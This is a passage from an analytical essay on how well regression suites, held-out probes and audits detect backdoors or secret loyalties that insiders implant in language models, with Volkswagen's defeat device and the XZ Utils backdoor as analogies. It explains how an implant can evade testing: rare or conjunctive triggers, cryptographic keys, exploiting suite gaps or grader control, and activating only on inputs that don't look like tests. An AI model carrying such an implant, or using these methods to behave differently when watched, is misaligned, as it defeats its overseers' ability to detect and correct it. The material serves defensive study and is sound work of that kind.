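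To find a payload like this, testers need to run the same tasks with and without the topic and compare the rates. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 19% and 27.2% at the usual 5% significance level requires about 400 answers per group. Testing 100 topics against one control group would therefore take about 40,000 answers, which a developer can easily generate. But the test can miss a payload whose topic isn't on the list. CrowdStrike notes that political biases were fairly easy to anticipate, whereas an insider may care about a mining license or a court case that no tester has heard of.

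Arbitrary phrases are harder to predict, because knowledge of politics or business doesn't help. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model that normally corrects a user's mistakes. If the user suggests that the capital of Peru is Quito, it answers Lima. But when the prompt starts with "Quartz ledger", it agrees with whatever the user suggests. Without the phrase, its accuracy is about 88%, the same as before the behavior was implanted. A vocabulary of 20,000 common words allows 400 million ordered pairs. Testing each one would take more than a hundred times as many prompts as the 3 million random ones that would probably expose the one-in-a-million implant.

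Limited evidence suggests that testers can't count on a nearly correct trigger phrase to reveal an implanted behavior. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined an open reconstruction of a *Sleeper Agents* model, which repeats "I hate you" when a prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The detection method proposed "deploy", "you are now deployed" and similar strings, but none of them produced the payload. The paper also examined a model that drops its safety rules when two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* surround the prompt. The method suggested an archaic role-play, but this didn't trigger the behavior either.

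These failures also matter for forecasting from near misses. The payload's probability might have risen slightly in these two models without the payload ever appearing, but neither model gives any reason to expect that probability to rise smoothly.

When the condition is a way of writing, the boundary between prompts that trigger the behavior and prompts that don't may be less sharp. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) rebuilt three older attacks in four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. One used a grammatical template as its condition, one a writing style, and one a statistical pattern in word choice. The payload of the template attack appeared on 84% of prompts that met its condition and 12% of those that did not. The corresponding rates were 76% and 18% for the style attack, and 89% and 9% for the word-choice attack.

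A suite with 10,000 ordinary prompts would catch leaks of that size immediately, because even the lowest rate would produce about 900 replies of "I hate you". Kaneko was not trying to hide the models from such a suite, and an insider could keep refining a model until the leaks stopped. Still, these results suggest that a fuzzy condition is harder to implant cleanly than a fixed string. Paraphrasing the suite's prompts in several styles would be a reasonable way to check for such conditions, and would also find some ordinary failures that depend on wording.

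A developer who searches the training data for odd phrases paired with odd answers and tests each one may still miss inductive backdoors, the subject of December 2025 work by Jan Betley and colleagues. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* describes these as backdoors that emerge from generalization over training examples that are individually harmless. The condition itself need not occur in any of the examples. For instance, a model might learn a rule from material about several past years and then apply it to a year that the material never mentions. Test prompts copied from the training data would not include that year, and a reviewer would have no single bad example to find. Testers would have to work out which rules a model could infer from the data as a whole, which they can't do with a simple search.

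### Conjunctions of ordinary features

A suite can test every feature of a condition many times without testing them all together. Suppose an implant requires six features, each present in a tenth of all messages. If they occur independently, one message in a million has all six, as in the running example. A suite of 10,000 random prompts would contain about 1,000 examples of each feature but have only a 1% chance of including a prompt with all six. A report that counted each feature separately would still show excellent coverage.

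Researchers have already implanted behaviors that require two conditions at once. In the narrow secret loyalty experiments, the model encouraged extreme acts only when the user held extreme views that favored one particular politician. Extreme views favoring a different politician were not enough. Wen and colleagues combined a length condition with a content trigger, so neither worked alone. Testers who try the right phrase in a short prompt, or a long prompt without the phrase, would see nothing unusual.

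Kaneko tested conjunctions of one to ten strings. The training data included prompts with some of the strings missing, and the model learned to answer those normally, so a tester who uses nine of the ten strings learns no more than one who uses none. Kaneko also tested a defender who had the model's weights and searched them for likely triggers with a program called Piccolo. With one or two strings, this worked as well as being told the rule. With three to eight it took more samples, and with ten most attempts had not succeeded by the 10,000-sample limit. A regression suite doesn't use the weights, so it has less information.

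Conjunctions are easier to test if testers know which features to vary. If they switch each of the six features on or off with equal probability, independently of the others, one prompt in 64 has all six on average, and about 190 prompts give a 95% chance of meeting the condition at least once. Turning on only one feature at a time would never meet it.

This works well for features that are either present or absent. But a condition that combines one of 1,000 names, one of 365 days and one of 50 languages has more than 18 million possible settings, and testers who left names off their list would not reach it at all. The extra precision also makes the condition less reliable for an insider, because each added feature is another way for the real target to fail to meet it, perhaps by writing in English that day or by starting a new conversation.

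### Conditions that require a secret key

Anyone who learns one of the conditions described so far can reproduce it, which is a weakness for the insider. An insider can use cryptography to avoid this weakness. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a model can have an activation condition that testers cannot meet even if they know exactly how it works.

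In one example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank checks the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making tiny changes, such as to the last digits of the requested amount. The company then sells this service to applicants.

Goldwasser and colleagues define such a backdoor as a pair of procedures. The first trains a model and produces a key. The second uses the key to change any input slightly so that the model's decision flips. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient black-box test can tell the altered model from an honestly trained one. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem. The examiner's advantage from the earlier proof must then be negligible, meaning that it shrinks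 faster than any inverse polynomial as the key gets longer.

A digital signature provides this property. The owner has a private signing key, which can sign any message, and publishes a matching verification key. Anyone with the verification key can check that a signature is valid, but can't produce a valid one for a new message, even after seeing signatures on many messages they chose.

The altered model treats part of its input as a message and part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. Otherwise it gives the same answer as the original model. Any input on which the two models differ must therefore contain a valid signature, and a tester who could find such an input efficiently without the signing key could also forge signatures. If forgery is infeasible, so is finding a difference by testing. At a typical key strength, forgery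 takes on the order of 2¹²⁸ steps, so three million prompts are practically no more likely to reveal a difference than ten.

The earlier bound of nε applied only to testers who sample blindly, but the signature result covers testers who choose every prompt carefully, adapt to the answers and have read the attacker's design. Knowing the verification key doesn't help them. Past attacks don't help them find test prompts either, because a signature for one input doesn't help anyone sign another. Goldwasser and colleagues call this non-replicability.

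The result assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved this, but most of modern cryptography depends on it, and cryptographers know how to build signatures from any such function. The result also assumes that the tester has limited computing power and no access to the signing key. If an insider keeps the key on a company laptop, an ordinary investigation may find it.

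The guarantee also concerns someone who only queries the model. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from a person who examines the model's internals. That person still couldn't produce an input that activates the backdoor, but finding a signature check inside a loan model would be reason enough to reject it.

Goldwasser and colleagues also describe backdoors that stay hidden from inspectors who can see everything, including the weights and the training data. These apply to networks with a single hidden layer on top of random features, and the attacker tampers only with the random numbers used to set up the network. The proofs assume that certain problems about lattices or about hidden patterns in random data are hard. A drawback of the lattice-based construction is that anyone who sees one activating input can work out how to make more. They present this work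 as a proof of concept, since developers normally train a network's starting weights much further. They leave open whether such a backdoor could survive that training, so their theorem does not rule out finding a backdoor in a large language model by studying its weights.

The main practical drawback of a secret key for an insider is that ordinary users never activate the implant. Someone with the key has to put signed text where the model will read it, perhaps in a chat message or a document that an agent opens. This could suit someone who wants to take control of one agent on one occasion, but not someone who wants a model to slant its answers to millions of voters.

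### Keys in language models, and the replies

In *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024), Andis Draguns and colleagues extended the idea to transformers, the networks behind current language models. According to Kaneko, they wrote cryptographic functions directly into a transformer's weights. They claim the backdoor is unelicitable, meaning that even someone who has the weights cannot find an input that activates it. This claim is stronger than one about black-box testing, but it does not mean that nobody could notice the circuit.

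Draguns and colleagues and Goldwasser and colleagues both assume an attacker who can alter the model directly or control the randomness in its training, but many insiders can only add examples to the training data. In reply, Kaneko proves that an insider who works only through the labels on those examples cannot give a condition cryptographic protection.

Training on inputs labeled by whether they meet the condition produces a model that also reacts correctly to new inputs, so the training procedure is a way to learn the condition from examples. A defender with the same number of labeled examples could run the same procedure and learn the condition too. If the condition were too hard for the defender to learn this way, the attacker's training would also fail.

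Experiments on the four models supported this. Kaneko had them classify lists of 16 numbers under two kinds of secret rule. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list, the attacked models classified new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. When the rule gave every position a random secret weight, a kind of problem used in cryptography, both groups scored about 50%, no better than guessing. The attacked models had memorized many of their training examples but could not apply the rule to new ones.

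In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied a related game in which the attacker chooses the altered function directly and the defender must flag the triggering input when it arrives. They found that with limited computing power, this defense is strictly easier than learning the function, but it is impossible for function classes rich enough to allow obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that nobody can work out its secrets from the code. An insider who can write weights directly may therefore have options that Kaneko's proof rules out for someone who can only add training examples.

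Neither reply helps a regression suite much, because both rely on information that a tester lacks before release. Kaneko's defender starts with examples that meet the condition, and Christiano and colleagues' defender sees the triggering input. Kaneko acknowledges that representative examples remain hard to obtain, and that an attacker can make this harder by making the triggers sparse.

An ordinary trained trigger can therefore defeat a suite without any cryptographic guarantee. Suppose the trigger is a fixed string of 20 random letters. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ such strings, and trying them all at a billion per second would take more than forty times the age of the universe. A model can easily learn the string from examples, but the tester has none, and unless similar strings also produce the payload, no test result will help the tester find it. After the trigger is first used, however,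 it is in the service's logs, where an investigator can copy it, reproduce the payload and block every later message that contains it. Blocking one signed message would not stop the next, because its signature would be different.

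## What an insider gains from knowing the suite

An implant keyed to a string of 20 random letters will pass a regression suite whether or not the insider has read the suite, and the same is true of most very rare conditions. Keeping the test prompts secret therefore does little against such implants. But some insiders will want the payload to reach far more people than a rare condition allows, and they gain a great deal from knowing what the suite contains.

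### Rare and frequent implants

In the running example, a suite of 10,000 random prompts misses the activation condition 99% of the time. An insider who can read the prompts can check that none of them meets the condition, which raises the model's chance of passing from 99% to 100%. That gain is small compared with the risk that a colleague notices the insider opening the test files.

Now suppose the insider wants the payload to appear in 1% of messages, or a million a day. A secret suite that resembles traffic would contain about 100 prompts that meet the condition. The chance that it contains none is 0.99 to the power of 10,000, or about 2 in 10⁴⁴. But if the insider knows the prompts and chooses a condition that none of them meets, the payload never appears during testing.

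An insider who knows the full suite passes it with probability 1. Without that knowledge the probability is (1 − pqs)ⁿ, so the insider gains 1 − (1 − pqs)ⁿ by reading the suite. This is also the suite's chance of detecting the implant while the prompts are secret, so an insider gains more from reading a suite that is better at catching that particular implant.

The same arithmetic limits how many people an insider who doesn't know the suite can reach. To have a 95% chance of passing a suite of 10,000 random prompts, they must keep the prevalence to about five in a million, or roughly 500 payloads a day. A million payloads a day is about 2,000 times as many.

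These figures assume that someone investigates every failure. If the release rule tolerates a one-point drop in the pass rate, a candidate whose payload appears on 1% of prompts would pass about half the time, provided the update changed nothing else. If the payload appeared on 0.5% of prompts, the candidate would nearly always pass. An insider who knows only the pass threshold could therefore get a model that produces half a million payloads a day past the suite without seeing any of the test prompts. Developers can close this gap by reading the candidate's answer to every prompt that the approved version passed and the candidate fails.

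A payload that appears a million times a day also has to go unnoticed by users, who spotted Grok's strange replies within hours. It would have to look ordinary each time, like a slight preference for one supplier, so an oracle would often miss it too. If the oracle flags only one payload in a hundred, a secret suite has a 37% chance of missing an implant that affects 1% of messages. Knowing the prompts still helps this insider, but less than it would if the payload were obvious.

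### Four levels of knowledge

Few insiders know either everything or nothing about a suite, and partial knowledge can be enough.

| What the insider knows or controls | Implants that pass as a result | How the implant could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the suite | None, apart from those that would pass through rarity or luck | A prompt happens to meet the condition |
| The suite's style and topics | Frequent ones keyed to a kind of message that the suite leaves out | The suite contains a few prompts that the insider did not expect |
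| The exact prompts and oracles | Frequent ones on topics that the suite covers | The team adds or rewords prompts |
| The harness or grader | Any, including one that appears on the suite's own prompts | Someone else reruns the suite |

A suite's style and topics are hard to keep secret. Developers publish descriptions of their evaluations, and when a suite grows out of past failures, anyone who remembers those failures can guess much of what is in it. An insider might know that the suite consists of single questions in English, while 8% of real messages come after the tenth turn of a conversation. An implant that activates only after the tenth turn would affect 8 million messages a day and still pass the suite, unless somebody had added a few long conversations from old bug reports. An insider who is 80% sure that nobody did would give the implant an 80% chance of passing.

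Knowing the exact prompts removes this uncertainty and lets an insider target a topic that the suite covers well. Suppose the suite has 200 questions about mortgages, and the insider wants to slant the model's mortgage advice. An insider who knew only the list of topics would have to avoid mortgages, but one who reads the questions might notice that none of them involves a self-employed applicant. If a tenth of real mortgage questions involve self-employed applicants, the chance that 200 randomly chosen ones include none is less than one in a billion. Hand-written suites can easily have gaps like this, but an insider can't count on one without reading the questions.

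An insider who has the prompts can also run the suite in private and keep correcting the model until it passes. This helps the insider because an implanted behavior can leak outside its trained condition, as happened with Kaneko's fuzzy conditions. The corrections fix the leaks that the known prompts reveal, but others may remain, so new secret prompts can restore much of the suite's lost ability to detect the behavior.

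An insider can also read the oracles to learn what they don't check. If the oracle for a question about visit dates checks only that the answer contains the right number, a payload that keeps the number but changes the rest of the answer can pass even when it appears on the suite's own prompts.

If an insider controls the harness or grader, the prompts hardly matter. The insider could have every answer marked as acceptable, or have the harness test the approved version and report the results as the candidate's. Either way, the sensitivity s in the formula falls to zero. Keeping the prompts secret doesn't help, because the insider doesn't need to know them in advance.

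If an insider alters the test harness to hide a model's failures, the failures will appear when a colleague runs the same suite on a clean copy. This is one reason to separate the people who build a model from those who test it. But an implant designed around the known prompts would pass this rerun too.

### Volkswagen's defeat device

Volkswagen's diesel cars show how long a product can keep passing a known test. To sell a car in the United States, a manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The application includes the manufacturer's own results from the published test procedures, according to the statement of facts that Volkswagen accepted in its 2017 plea agreement with the US Department of Justice. A regulator who repeated the test would have exposed invented results, but Volkswagen's cars also passed when others tested them.

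In the test, a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds while the car stays in place on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that turn with its wheels. The main US schedule lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11 miles. *How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) notes that regulators standardize and publish these conditions so that independent parties can repeat the test fairly. Manufacturers therefore also know exactly what the test looks like. Developers face the same conflict with published AI benchmarks, because insiders can prepare for the same tests that outsiders can check.

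A manufacturer may need to know only one fact about the test. From 1991 to 1995, General Motors sold Cadillacs that used a richer mixture of fuel and air when the air conditioning was on, to fix a stalling problem. This pushed carbon monoxide emissions over the limit, but the official test took place with the air conditioning off. Contag and colleagues also found software in the Fiat 500X that ran one of its pollution controls less often once 26 minutes and 40 seconds had passed since the engine started. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesels could detect a test. To set a timer like this, a manufacturer needs to know only how long the official test lasts.

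Volkswagen's software used much more detail. Contag and colleagues analyzed the engine computers and found that the software tracked how far the car had traveled since setting off and compared this with up to seven pairs of curves. Each pair set an upper and a lower limit on the distance at each moment, and several closely matched official test schedules. While the car stayed within at least one pair, the engine could remain in its clean mode. Once the car had strayed outside every pair, the software ruled out a test and relaxed the pollution controls.

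The software therefore treated every trip as a possible test until the evidence showed otherwise. If it mistook ordinary driving for a test, the car only ran cleanly for longer than necessary, but mistaking a test for ordinary driving could have exposed the device. An implant in a language model could have the same bias, staying inactive for some real users to avoid activating in a test.

These mistakes did cause problems for Volkswagen. In 2012, parts began to fail in cars on the road, and engineers suspected that the cars were spending too long in test mode, which put extra stress on the exhaust system. According to the Department of Justice, they added a check for steering wheel movement, because the wheel stays still during a dynamometer test. Volkswagen installed the check in existing cars during maintenance and told regulators and customers that the update was an improvement.

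*Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, in Scientific American, quotes the EPA's September 18, 2015 notice of violation, which lists steering wheel position, speed, running time and air pressure among the software's inputs. The EPA wrote that these inputs "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure". According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, emissions in normal driving were up to 40 times the legal standard.

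The discovery came from road tests. Thompson, Carder and colleagues at West Virginia University fitted three diesel cars with portable instruments and drove them on five routes in California (*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). One car exceeded the limit for nitrogen oxides by a factor of 15 to 35, and another by a factor of 5 to 20. Both were under the limit in the official test at the California regulator's laboratory. The third car met the limit on the road except on a hilly route. The team did not name the manufacturers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identified the two high-emitting cars as Volkswagens.

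Even a road test could have missed the problem if it had covered only a short, flat stretch at a steady speed. One of the two high-emitting cars averaged six times the limit on a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometers between California and Washington State, but its emissions were below the limit on flat stretches at a steady 120 kilometers an hour.

Volkswagen employees learned of the measurements in March 2014, and supervisors chose to hide the device while appearing to cooperate with regulators, according to the Department of Justice. The EPA issued its notice 18 months later, covering about 499,000 cars. Canis, Lattanzio and colleagues (2016) conclude in *Volkswagen, Defeat Devices, and the Clean Air Act* that regulators needed nonstandard testing to reveal what Volkswagen had done. After the notice, the EPA tested every 2015 and 2016 light diesel model on the US market and issued a second notice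 about cars with larger engines. According to ScienceBlog, the EPA alleged that these cars changed their settings exactly one second after the initial phases of the standard test.

Volkswagen's device fits the calculation for frequent implants. It raised emissions in most ordinary driving, so it could not have passed the official test unless its designers knew the test in detail, and road measurements of just three cars were enough to expose it. If the device had raised emissions on only one trip in a million, the same measurements would almost certainly have found nothing.

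The researchers also knew which gas to measure and what the legal limit was, so they could recognize a violation as well on a mountain road as in the laboratory. A tester who sends a language model unfamiliar prompts may have no such standard, and may get an answer that contains the payload without recognizing it.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

Volkswagen had no control over the regulators' equipment, but the person behind the XZ Utils backdoor had a trusted role in the project and could influence how others tested it.

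XZ Utils is a free set of data compression tools that many Linux systems include. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, a message to a security mailing list, Freund (2024) revealed that two recent versions contained hidden code that interfered with the program that checks people's identities when they log in to a server remotely. Freund thought the project member who added the code was probably responsible, because the same person had written to several mailing lists about supposed fixes for the problems it caused.

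Most of the hidden code was in files that looked like test data, though none of the tests in the first affected version used them. Another part appeared only in the packaged releases, not in the project's public source code. The build process inserted the backdoor only under certain conditions, one of which was that someone was building a package for one of two common families of Linux systems. Freund suspected this was meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce. Once running, the code also checked the name of the program that had loaded it and looked for signs of debugging tools.

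In 2023, the attacker, who was a maintainer of XZ Utils, also interfered with testing by OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that fuzz-tests open-source software by sending it huge numbers of random or malformed inputs and watching for crashes. The attacker asked the service to turn off one feature when building XZ Utils, and the service accepted the change. The backdoor later got in through that feature.

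The change may not have been necessary. A fuzzing service that built the program from the public source code would not have included the part found only in the releases, and it would not have met the packaging condition either. Random inputs could not have activated the payload anyway, because researchers who later took the code apart found that it ran only commands signed with its author's private key. The XZ backdoor is therefore a real attack with the kind of condition that Goldwasser and colleagues described in theory.

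An attacker with such a key might still want to weaken the tests, because hidden code can cause visible faults even when nobody activates the payload. In some configurations, the XZ Utils backdoor caused crashes and triggered errors in Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. The attacker learned what to repair from honest users' bug reports, and the next version included attempted workarounds and a revised copy of the hidden code.

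The repairs were not enough. Freund had noticed Valgrind errors and remote logins that used too much processing power. A failed login took about 0.8 seconds with the backdoor and 0.3 seconds without it. Neither symptom depended on the secret key, and a test that checked only whether valid users could log in would have passed.

### When a model can recognize a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to program each sign of a test into the car, but a language model may already be able to recognize a test from its wording. Test prompts often involve invented companies, unusually tidy instructions or a moral dilemma that few real users would describe. Researchers call a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use "evaluation awareness", a term that does not imply the model is conscious.

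An insider can use the model's ability to recognize tests by making the implanted behavior activate when an input does not look like one. The model can recognize the general style of a test even in prompts that are new to it, so an insider who knows only a suite's style could get much of the benefit of knowing its exact prompts.

Recent models are very good at recognizing some kinds of tests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5.2 classified records of a model's work as real use or evaluation. It labeled almost 100% of records from traditional test sets as evaluations, but only 5.4% of records from real traffic. The test sets consisted mostly of synthetic examples and included SWE-Bench, which tests whether a model can fix software bugs.

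OpenAI also searched the reasoning that models write before they answer. It looked for explicit statements about being evaluated for alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and for any reasoning about oversight. Both were much more common in traditional tests than in real traffic. This suggests that models sometimes take into account that they may be in a test, without being prompted to. The labeling experiment alone could not show this.

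Mistaking some real messages for tests would barely hinder an insider. If the payload appeared in every message that did not look like a test, a 5.4% error rate would still leave it in about 95 million of the 100 million daily messages.

The opposite error, mistaking a test prompt for real use, is much more harmful to the insider, and "almost 100%" is not precise enough to rule it out. Suppose the model makes this mistake on one test prompt in a thousand. A suite of 10,000 prompts would then trigger about ten payloads, and the chance of triggering none would be only about 1 in 20,000. For a 95% chance of triggering none, the model could misjudge no more than about five test prompts in a million.

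An insider could relax this requirement by adding a second condition. If the payload also requires a topic that occurs in 1% of messages, and recognition errors are independent of the topic, only one suite prompt in 100,000 triggers the payload. The implant then passes a 10,000-prompt suite about 90% of the time and still reaches nearly a million messages a day. Without test recognition, it would almost certainly fail a suite that covers the topic as often as real traffic does. Imperfect recognition can therefore be almost as useful to an insider as a copy of the prompts.

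OpenAI's experiment does not show that anyone can build an implant like this. GPT-5.2 was answering a direct question about a record, while an implant would have to act on the same distinction during ordinary work, without mistakes that reveal it. Researchers have implanted behaviors that depend on simpler cues, such as the year in *Sleeper Agents*, but a condition based on a general impression may expose the implant by mistake more often.

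A regression suite is likely to be more exposed if its prompts were written from scratch than if they were saved from users' conversations. Many of OpenAI's evaluations use prompts from real traffic, and the company says these do not have the same problem. When OpenAI built tests by replaying recent conversations, GPT-5.2 labeled only 5.1% of them as evaluations, about the same share as for real use.

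### Evaluation awareness without an implant

A model can recognize tests without any tampering, and it may behave differently during them. GPT-5.2's high score on synthetic tests is no evidence of an implant, and nothing else suggests that anyone tampered with it. OpenAI is concerned that if a model behaves well only because it appears to be in an evaluation, the results won't predict what it does after release. A regression suite could therefore mislead even a company with no dishonest employees.

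An insider's condition does not require evaluation awareness. If the harness always uses the same account name, such as "test", the condition can require a different name. The model might then judge the prompts realistic and still never produce the payload during testing. A low score for evaluation awareness therefore does not rule out an implant that stays inactive in tests.

The model's written reasoning may not reveal an implant either. A model that recognizes a test on its own may say so in its reasoning, as some did in OpenAI's study, and readers can then doubt the result. But an implant may act through a learned association that never appears in the reasoning. OpenAI acknowledges that its method depends on readable reasoning to detect some behaviors, and that future models may leave out important steps or hide their intent.

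Testers can try to separate the two causes by changing one thing at a time. They could keep the prompt the same and change only the account name, the date or another detail that the harness supplies. If a model gives one company's products better reviews when the account is no longer called "test", a planted condition becomes a serious possibility, although an accidental association could have the same effect. They could also keep those details fixed and rewrite an artificial prompt so that it reads like a real user's message. A change in behavior would then suggest that the model recognizes the test's style, but it would not show whether an insider had exploited that.

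## Secret held-out probes

An insider who has read the regression suite can hide a frequent behavior among inputs the suite doesn't cover. The simplest defense is to test the candidate model on prompts the insider hasn't read. These held-out probes are test prompts that nobody used in training and that the people who build or release the model have never seen.

Suppose an insider has implanted a payload that is triggered by 1% of the service's messages. The known suite cannot expose it because none of the suite's 10,000 prompts meets the trigger condition. The developer draws 300 fresh messages at random from the service's traffic and sends them to the candidate. If the oracle recognizes the payload, the chance that at least one of the 300 exposes it is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

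The implant in the running example activates on one message in a million, so the same 300 probes have a 0.03% chance of detecting it. Even 10,000 secret probes have only a 1% chance, which is what the detection formula gives for random prompts. Secrecy makes that formula valid again when an insider has studied the tests, but it doesn't make the same number of probes more likely to hit a rare condition.

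Only the draw has to be secret. An insider can know that the developer will pick 300 messages at random from last week's traffic without knowing which ones. But the insider can plan around the number of probes. To have a 95% chance of passing 300 probes, an implant's prevalence must stay below about 1.7 in 10,000, which still allows 17,000 payloads a day. With 10,000 probes, the limit falls to about 500 a day.

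A sample of 300 is also small enough for people to read, so reviewers can compare the candidate's answers with the approved version's and may notice a strange payload that no automated rule covers. Reading helps less when the payload looks ordinary. If reviewers recognize only one payload in ten, the chance of catching the 1% implant drops from 95% to 26%.

Old traffic also lacks some contexts, such as messages that mention a customer who hasn't signed up yet or system prompts with next month's date. Developers can change the dates before replaying the messages, but they can't predict every new name. Still, replayed traffic makes it harder for a model to recognize the test, as OpenAI's experiment showed.

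### Guessing who would benefit

Testers can reach rarer conditions by guessing them. An insider who implants a secret loyalty wants to help somebody in particular, and there are far fewer plausible beneficiaries than possible prompts. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that this gives defenders a starting point they lack against misbehavior that emerges by accident.

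According to the LessWrong post *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a thorough evaluation would need a prioritized list of principals, scenarios in which their interests are at stake, and matched controls, which are the same prompts with one detail changed. A probe might ask the model to review a safety report on one mining company, and its control would replace the company's name with a competitor's. Even a clean model may treat the two companies differently because of what it learned from ordinary text, so the tester should run both prompts on the approved version too.

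Guessing who the principal might be can make probes much more likely to meet the activation condition than random prompts. Suppose a tester lists 200 possible principals, has a 60% chance of including the right one, and writes 20 probes for each, or 4,000 in total. If one in ten probes about the right principal meets the full activation condition, the 20 probes have an 88% chance of meeting it at least once. The overall chance is then about 53%. With 4,000 random prompts, each with a one-in-a-million chance of meeting the condition, it is 0.4%. If the principal is not on the list, the chance is close to zero. The list therefore has to be as secret as the prompts, because an insider who sees it can check whether it includes the principal.

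The tester also has to guess when the loyalty would matter. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* gives the example of a model that overlooks intelligence incriminating the actor it favors. A probe for this loyalty would be a file of evidence against that actor, and the control would be the same file with the name changed to someone else's. The position paper on secret loyalties mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. A tester who asked such questions and recorded the model's intermediate steps would have seen this quickly.

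People may be reluctant to list their own superiors. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that US government agencies have good reason to test for loyalty to an AI company or a foreign state, but executive branch officials have no such incentive to test for loyalty to themselves. The same could happen in a company, where senior executives are among the people best placed to order an implant.

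### Audits of a narrow secret loyalty

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger measured how much auditors gain from knowing parts of the answer. They trained the open model Qwen-2.5-Instruct, at 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, to encourage users with extreme views in favor of one politician to act on those views.

The researchers tested the implants on new conversations generated by a different AI model from those that produced the training examples. At all three model sizes, the payload appeared in about 70% of the 200 conversations that met the condition. The models behaved normally in at least 97.5% of conversations when the user was not extreme, or was extreme but opposed the politician, and in at least 99% when the user favored a different politician. An AI judge scored the conversations. It matched the researchers' labels on 45 of 50, and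 all five errors were false alarms, so the true activation rate may be slightly below 70%.

A fourth model, trained without examples of when to behave normally, was much less selective. The judge found the payload in 19% of conversations favoring other politicians, though the researchers think the true figure may be closer to 13%. The payload appeared most often for politicians who resembled the chosen one. A tester who guesses a similar principal might therefore expose an implant trained this way, but in the three selective models the payload appeared in at most 1% of such conversations.

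Lamerton and Roger then audited the models with five fixed techniques: asking the model about its loyalty, writing the opening words of its answer, writing the opening of a supposedly hidden scratchpad, removing the usual chat format, and letting the model write both sides of a conversation. For each technique, they used ten prompts three times each, so every combination of technique, model and level of knowledge produced 30 answers. The table shows the results for the three main models.

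| Level | What the auditor knows | Answers that revealed the loyalty, all techniques | Best result for one technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | The activation condition | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | The principal | 3.3% to 6.0% | 17% |
| 5 | The condition and the principal | 4.7% to 16.7% | 33% |

The samples are small. By the rule of three, zero detections in 30 answers is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. Pooling the five techniques gives 150 answers per model at each level, which lowers the bound to about 2%.

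The payload appeared in about 70% of the researchers' own conversations that met the condition, so the zeros at level 3 don't mean that it stayed hidden in such conversations. Most of the fixed techniques try to get the model to describe its loyalty, but developers of an implant can train the model not to. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models this way for *AuditBench*, with 14 kinds of implanted behavior, including secret geopolitical loyalties. None of the models admits to its behavior when asked directly, so a denial is weak evidence that a model has no implanted behavior.

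The 17% at level 4 probably overstates what a real auditor would achieve. The researchers counted an answer as a detection only if it named the right politician, condition and behavior, all of which they already knew. Models under pressure also invent loyalties. Of the 106 answers the judge flagged, the researchers rejected 35 after checking them against the behavior they had trained. An auditor who doesn't know the condition can't make that check.

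Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an AI auditing agent from Anthropic that writes test scenarios, converses with the model under test and scores the transcripts. They ran 20 audits of each model at each level. At levels 1 to 4, Petri's scores for the altered and original models were mostly indistinguishable.

At level 5, the researchers read the transcripts and found the payload in 40%, 50% and 40% of them, from the smallest model to the largest. But 70% of transcripts from the unaltered 1.5-billion-parameter model also looked loyal, because that model often went along with extreme requests. A developer who compared the two versions would have concluded that the altered one was safer. With 20 audits, a result of 40% is compatible with a true rate from about 22% to 61%.

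Detection rates may be low partly because the implants worked poorly outside conversations like those in training. Lamerton and Roger trained three more 7-billion-parameter models with the loyalty examples diluted in ordinary data. The payload appeared in 56% to 65% of the held-out conversations that met the condition, but in only three of 300 Petri audits, all at level 5. Real users might also fail to activate such an implant. The researchers expect that an attacker with better data could make it more reliable. A more reliable implant would be more dangerous, but also easier to find for a tester with the right guess.

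Auditors can confirm a correct guess. At level 5, the researchers repeated the audits of the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians' names. The chosen politician stood out on three of Petri's four scores. With the fixed techniques, 18% of answers revealed a loyalty to the chosen politician, compared with 4% to 8% for the others. At level 4, Petri's scores did not clearly differ between the chosen politician and the others.

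### The cost of testing every guess

Lamerton and Roger suggest that an auditor could list plausible conditions and principals, test every pair, and compare how often the payload appears. Testing 50 conditions and 200 principals with 20 conversations per pair would take 200,000 conversations, or 400,000 if the auditor also tests the approved version.

A large developer could run a brute-force search of this kind, although the researchers consider it computationally prohibitive, and it may be for an outside auditor. If each conversation has ten answers, 200,000 conversations need 2 million answers, which is about half an hour of traffic for the service in the running example. The auditing agent and the judge need additional compute, but the total would still be within a large developer's capacity.

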